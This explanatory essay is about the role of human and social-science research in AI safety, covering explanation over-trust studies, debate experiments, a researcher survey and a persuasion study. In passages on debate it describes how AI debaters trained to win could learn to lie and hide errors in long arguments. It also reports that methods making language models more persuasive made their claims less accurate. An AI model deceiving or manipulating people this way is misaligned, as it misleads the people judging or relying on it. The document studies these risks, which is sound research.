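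In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that vague goals make such problems worse. For example, the developers of a model that links objects in a picture to the wider scene took this ability as evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that using the everyday word skips the question of whether the model does anything like human imagination. They also argue that any definition of intelligence contains a judgement about which abilities are worth having, and that researchers often present this judgement as a technical choice. Their main target is the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, but people who want to build it can accept both points.

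### Explanations that people trusted too much

Technical work in explainable AI relied on an untested assumption about people. Researchers in this field develop ways to show why a model gave an answer, for example by highlighting the words that led it to classify a review as positive. Many of them expected explanations to help people notice when the model was wrong.

Several experiments seemed to confirm this, because people made better decisions when the AI explained its advice. But the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people could tell fake reviews from real ones 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with AI advice. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so involving people made the decisions less accurate.

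Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, designed a fairer test with 1,626 participants, who judged beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. But explaining the advice did not improve results significantly more than showing how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

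An average can hide this effect. Here is an invented example with 100 reviews, of which the AI classifies 80 correctly.

| | Accepts correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 74 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 80 |

The totals are the same, but the person with explanations catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. If the additional mistakes they miss are the dangerous ones, the explanations have made the system less safe.

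Bansal and colleagues then also explained the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Their participants were crowd workers doing tasks that need no special knowledge, so doctors or engineers might use explanations better. Still, the experiment shows that it isn't safe to assume an explanation helps.

Few researchers in explainable AI seem to have tested their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Only 253 papers had such terms, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported tests of their explanations on people.

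The true share is probably much higher. The search terms didn't include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, so the search will have missed many papers. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five, still a minority, had tested their methods on users. Some of the tests Suh and colleagues found were poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and many tests merely asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

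### The call for social scientists

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, made the best-known argument for studying people in AI safety in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They point out that many alignment methods train AI systems on people's judgements. If those judgements are bad, a system that learns them perfectly will still be badly aligned.

Their main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Because the systems learn to win, the training rewards honesty if honest arguments persuade people better than the best available lies, and rewards lying if they don't. Whether debate works therefore depends partly on how well people can judge these arguments, which nobody knew in 2019.

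AI systems of the time couldn't hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in all three roles. Such an experiment requires careful design but no machine learning. The experimenters must know the right answer, the wrong answer must be plausible, and the judge must not be able to spot the liar from a hesitation or a facial expression.

In an informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science with a layperson as judge, and the judge believed the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised this. In the next trial, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. The trials exposed a flaw in the format years before anyone could have tested it with AI, although two debates prove very little.

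In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on further debates between people at OpenAI. Dishonest debaters had exploited ambiguous wording, so the researchers added a form of cross-examination. They also found a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater could hide an error in a long argument, and the honest debater might know that the conclusion was wrong but be unable to find the error. If the argument has 100 steps and the judge has time to check one at random, the chance of finding the error is 1%.

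Later experiments had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one short argument for each side didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters argue over several rounds about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. So the format seems to matter a lot, as Irving and Askell suspected.

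These experiments changed how researchers designed debate, as Irving and Askell wanted, but did not create many jobs for social scientists. In 2022 Vael Gates, who had trained in cognitive science, advised social scientists interested in AI safety to consider technical research, governance, support roles or community building instead.

### What researchers in the field think

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. They asked about human research, meaning research that collects data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (such as psychology or the study of how people use computers), 25 governance and 10 philosophy or other normative work.

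Researchers in every discipline said they would value doing more human research than they did. This was true of every kind the survey covered, from interviews to laboratory experiments. Respondents also preferred field studies to laboratory studies, which suggests they care about how people behave in real situations. But the survey didn't measure whether they also wanted to do more theory or build more benchmarks. Busy people may want to do more of everything, so these answers don't show that human research is especially neglected.

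Bo and colleagues then described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for each. Some methods involved people, such as testing programmers' skills over several years, and others didn't, such as building an automated benchmark. Technical researchers favoured human methods less than sociotechnical researchers did. The difference between their ratings of human and other methods was 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale (β = −0.32, p = .017).

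Adding up their published estimates gives the average preference for human methods in each case. A positive number means respondents rated human methods as more useful.

| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (high risk, current) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (high risk, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills (low risk, current) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
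| Loss of languages (low risk, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

On these estimates, technical researchers rate human research above other methods for biased decisions and about equal to them for human extinction. Bo and colleagues say that technical researchers undervalue human methods, but the survey shows only that they disagree with sociotechnical researchers, who may overvalue the methods they were trained in.

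The survey also gave only one example of each kind of risk, so the answers may depend on which methods it listed. For human extinction, the human methods were working with expert red-teamers, who try to make a system fail, and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems. A respondent could have a low opinion of both and still support other research on people.

Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers. This fits the separation between safety and ethics research in co-authorship data. One technical interviewee said that defining a bad output was the really hard part, and that their own work had assumed somebody else had already done it.

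### Why they don't do more of it

Respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected their human research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, the highest rating, followed by lack of funding (2.3), participants (1.8) and collaborators (1.7). Fears about career damage averaged only 0.9. Uncertainty about how to do human research averaged 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.9 among sociotechnical ones. This is probably the easiest obstacle for an organisation to remove, since it can hire someone who knows how to do such research.

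Studying people can cost far more than computational research. One interviewee abandoned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI because it would have cost about $300,000 and a major grant had fallen through. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are extremes, since a simple online survey costs far less than a brain study and training a large model costs far more than $1,000. Still, a doctoral student choosing a project will notice the difference.

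Some obstacles were social. Supervisors or institutions discouraged several junior researchers from studying people. One interviewee in a very theoretical group avoided human studies because colleagues might conclude that she was there only because she was a woman, doing "woman" research. So an organisation can recruit people with different interests and still push them towards the same work as everyone else, even if no rule forbids other work.

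Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended a conference on safe and ethical AI, and added others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. About 71% of respondents worked or studied at universities, and only seven worked in industry. People who think human research is a waste of time were less likely to answer a survey about it, and even less likely to volunteer for an interview, so the finding that every discipline values human research is weaker than it sounds. Bo and colleagues, who all do human research, think the true differences between disciplines are larger than they found. They would be right if the missing sceptics are mostly technical researchers, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the survey.

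### Human-washing

If reviewers and funders start to expect human research, some teams will add participants just to satisfy them. Bo and colleagues call this "human-washing", which means involving people superficially so that a study looks valid. A developer might show ten colleagues an explanation, ask whether they like it and report that users found it helpful. This could be worse than no test, because readers will think somebody has checked that the explanation helps users.

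The same thing can happen with ethics. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) describes a data science assignment in which students used medical records to predict insurance risk and had to delete patients whose data were far from the norm. A discussion question asked who these patients were and how the model might harm them. The assignment then continued with the patients deleted, and an automatic grader marked the result, so nothing the students said in the discussion could have changed the rest of the assignment. This is the students' account, and the teachers may have had good reasons for the exercise.

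A team can guard against this by writing down before the study which results would make it change the system. If the team can't think of any, the study probably isn't worth the participants' time.

### How specialists learn to work together

To improve an evaluation, a psychologist has to understand what the engineers are talking about, but she may not need to become an engineer. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with the people who do it. Interactional expertise usually comes from spending a long time with those people.

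Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test of his interactional expertise, he and a physicist each answered a set of questions about the subject, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins. He could not have built a detector, but he could have told the physicists when a plan made no sense to him and understood their reply.

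The historian Peter Galison studied groups that understand each other much less well. He compared the places where physicists and engineers cooperate to trading zones, where peoples with different languages and customs exchange goods. They have to agree on the terms of the exchange, but not on what the goods mean. They often develop a simplified shared language, or pidgin. Galison's examples include the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, where theoretical physicists learned to express their results in a form that radio engineers could use.

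A specialist who joins a technical team for a year or more can acquire interactional expertise and be present for the small decisions the team makes outside meetings. If no specialist can stay that long, the groups can work on a shared object, such as an evaluation. An engineer may see the evaluation as software to run and a psychologist may see it as a measurement of attitudes, but they only need to agree on what each part must do.

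In either case, the specialists should help define the problem, because a psychologist who joins after the data are collected can usually do little except explain what went wrong. People who know a method should also review the work that uses it, since an engineer may reject ten careful interviews because ten is a small number, and an anthropologist may miss an error in the code that ruins an experiment.

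A trading zone can also be unequal. If the engineers control the budget and the release date, the shared language may consist mostly of engineering terms, and the psychologist may learn to propose only what the engineers already want. Someone in the organisation therefore needs the authority to delay a release when a study of users finds serious problems.

### A persuasion test from start to finish

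Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new chatbot could help a political campaign change people's minds. This invented study shows who might make each decision.

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| What the result is for | Policy staff, who will use it to decide whether to ask for more safeguards |
| What "persuaded" means | A political psychologist, who chooses a 0–100 scale of support for a policy and measures it again after a month |
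| How the chatbot behaves | An engineer, who sets it up as a determined campaign would and keeps the same version throughout |
| What to compare it with | The psychologist and the policy staff together |
| How many people take part | A statistician |
| What participants must know | An ethics committee, which requires the team to correct false claims afterwards |
| Whether to publish | The institute, under an agreement that the developer can't block publication |

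The chatbot's measured effect depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose average support is 50 among people who read nothing, 56 among those who read a campaigner's leaflet, and 60 among those who talk to the chatbot. A study without the leaflet group would measure a 10-point effect. But campaigns already have leaflets, so the chatbot adds only 4 points to what they can do now.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25, the team needs about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 610 per group for a 4-point difference. Choosing the leaflet as the comparison therefore means recruiting about six times as many people, which the team needs to know before it sets a budget.

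The team writes down its analysis plan before collecting data. Afterwards, fact-checkers check the claims without knowing which came from the chatbot and which from the leaflet. The engineer is responsible for the report's description of the model, and the psychologist for its claims about attitudes. Each part goes to a reviewer who knows the method.

AISI took part in a real, much larger study of this kind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it well, increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger or tailoring its arguments to each person did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The researchers needed an experiment with people to find out what persuaded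 them, though a benchmark could have measured the models' accuracy. The results also give engineers a reason to examine how even fairly small models were trained and instructed.

### Objections to human research

Researchers in several disciplines think that much research on how people interact with AI is bad. A policy manager told Bo and colleagues that existing trials were poorly designed and lacked proper controls, and a philosopher criticised how studies measure trust. The leaflet example shows how much a weak control can matter. These problems are reasons to involve people who know how to design experiments, which many technical teams don't do.

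Technical research can also have weak evidence. Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers found no independent checks, and only four of the papers reported how their methods performed in the worst case or under attack. A reviewer who rejects an interview study for weak evidence should hold a benchmark paper to the same standard.

Technical researchers also worry that studies take too long. If a study takes nine months and developers release a new model every three, the results will describe a model that few people still use. Irving and Askell replied in 2019 that "The algorithms may change; humans will not." That is only partly right, since people who have used chatbots for years may respond to them differently from new users. Irving and Askell also argued, more convincingly, that a finding about which form of debate works better is more likely to hold for future models than a finding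 that debate works 84% of the time.

Teams can also save time by reusing a design. A team spends much of the first nine months choosing measures, getting ethical approval and finding participants. It can then repeat the persuasion test on the next model far more quickly, though it should recruit a new comparison group because opinions may have changed.

Some researchers would rather use language models to simulate the participants. This is cheap and fast, and may be the only practical way to study effects on a whole population. But a simulation is only useful if the simulated people respond as real people do, and researchers have to check that with real people first. In explainable AI, the mistaken assumption was about how people would respond, so a simulation built on the same assumption would have repeated the mistake.

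Ten interviews can show that a problem exists and how it arises, though not how common it is, so the objection to small interview studies is partly a misunderstanding. For example, one judge's misunderstanding revealed a flaw in the debate format. Researchers in human–computer interaction, who study how people use computers, had a similar argument. According to Bo and colleagues, the field began with the quantitative methods of engineering and accepted qualitative ones only after years of deliberate advocacy, and some of its researchers still dismiss or misread them. If AI safety researchers also came to accept qualitative methods, they would change what they accept as evidence as well as what they study, which would be closer to a paradigm change than adding a new topic.

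### A philosopher at an AI company

Askell, a philosopher by training, later moved to Anthropic, where she leads work on the character of its Claude models. She was the main author of the constitution that the company published in January 2026, a long document describing the values it wants Claude to have. An earlier version was mostly a list of principles. The new one explains the reasons behind them and relies more on the model's judgement, because its authors expected that a model trained on narrow rules might apply them badly in situations nobody had foreseen.

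Anthropic uses the document in training, so a philosopher's work directly affects a technical product. It is harder to say whether that work makes the product safer, because the company changed its models, data and training methods over the same period and hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on the old principles. Such a comparison would need engineers to train the two models, and philosophers and social scientists to help decide which behaved better.
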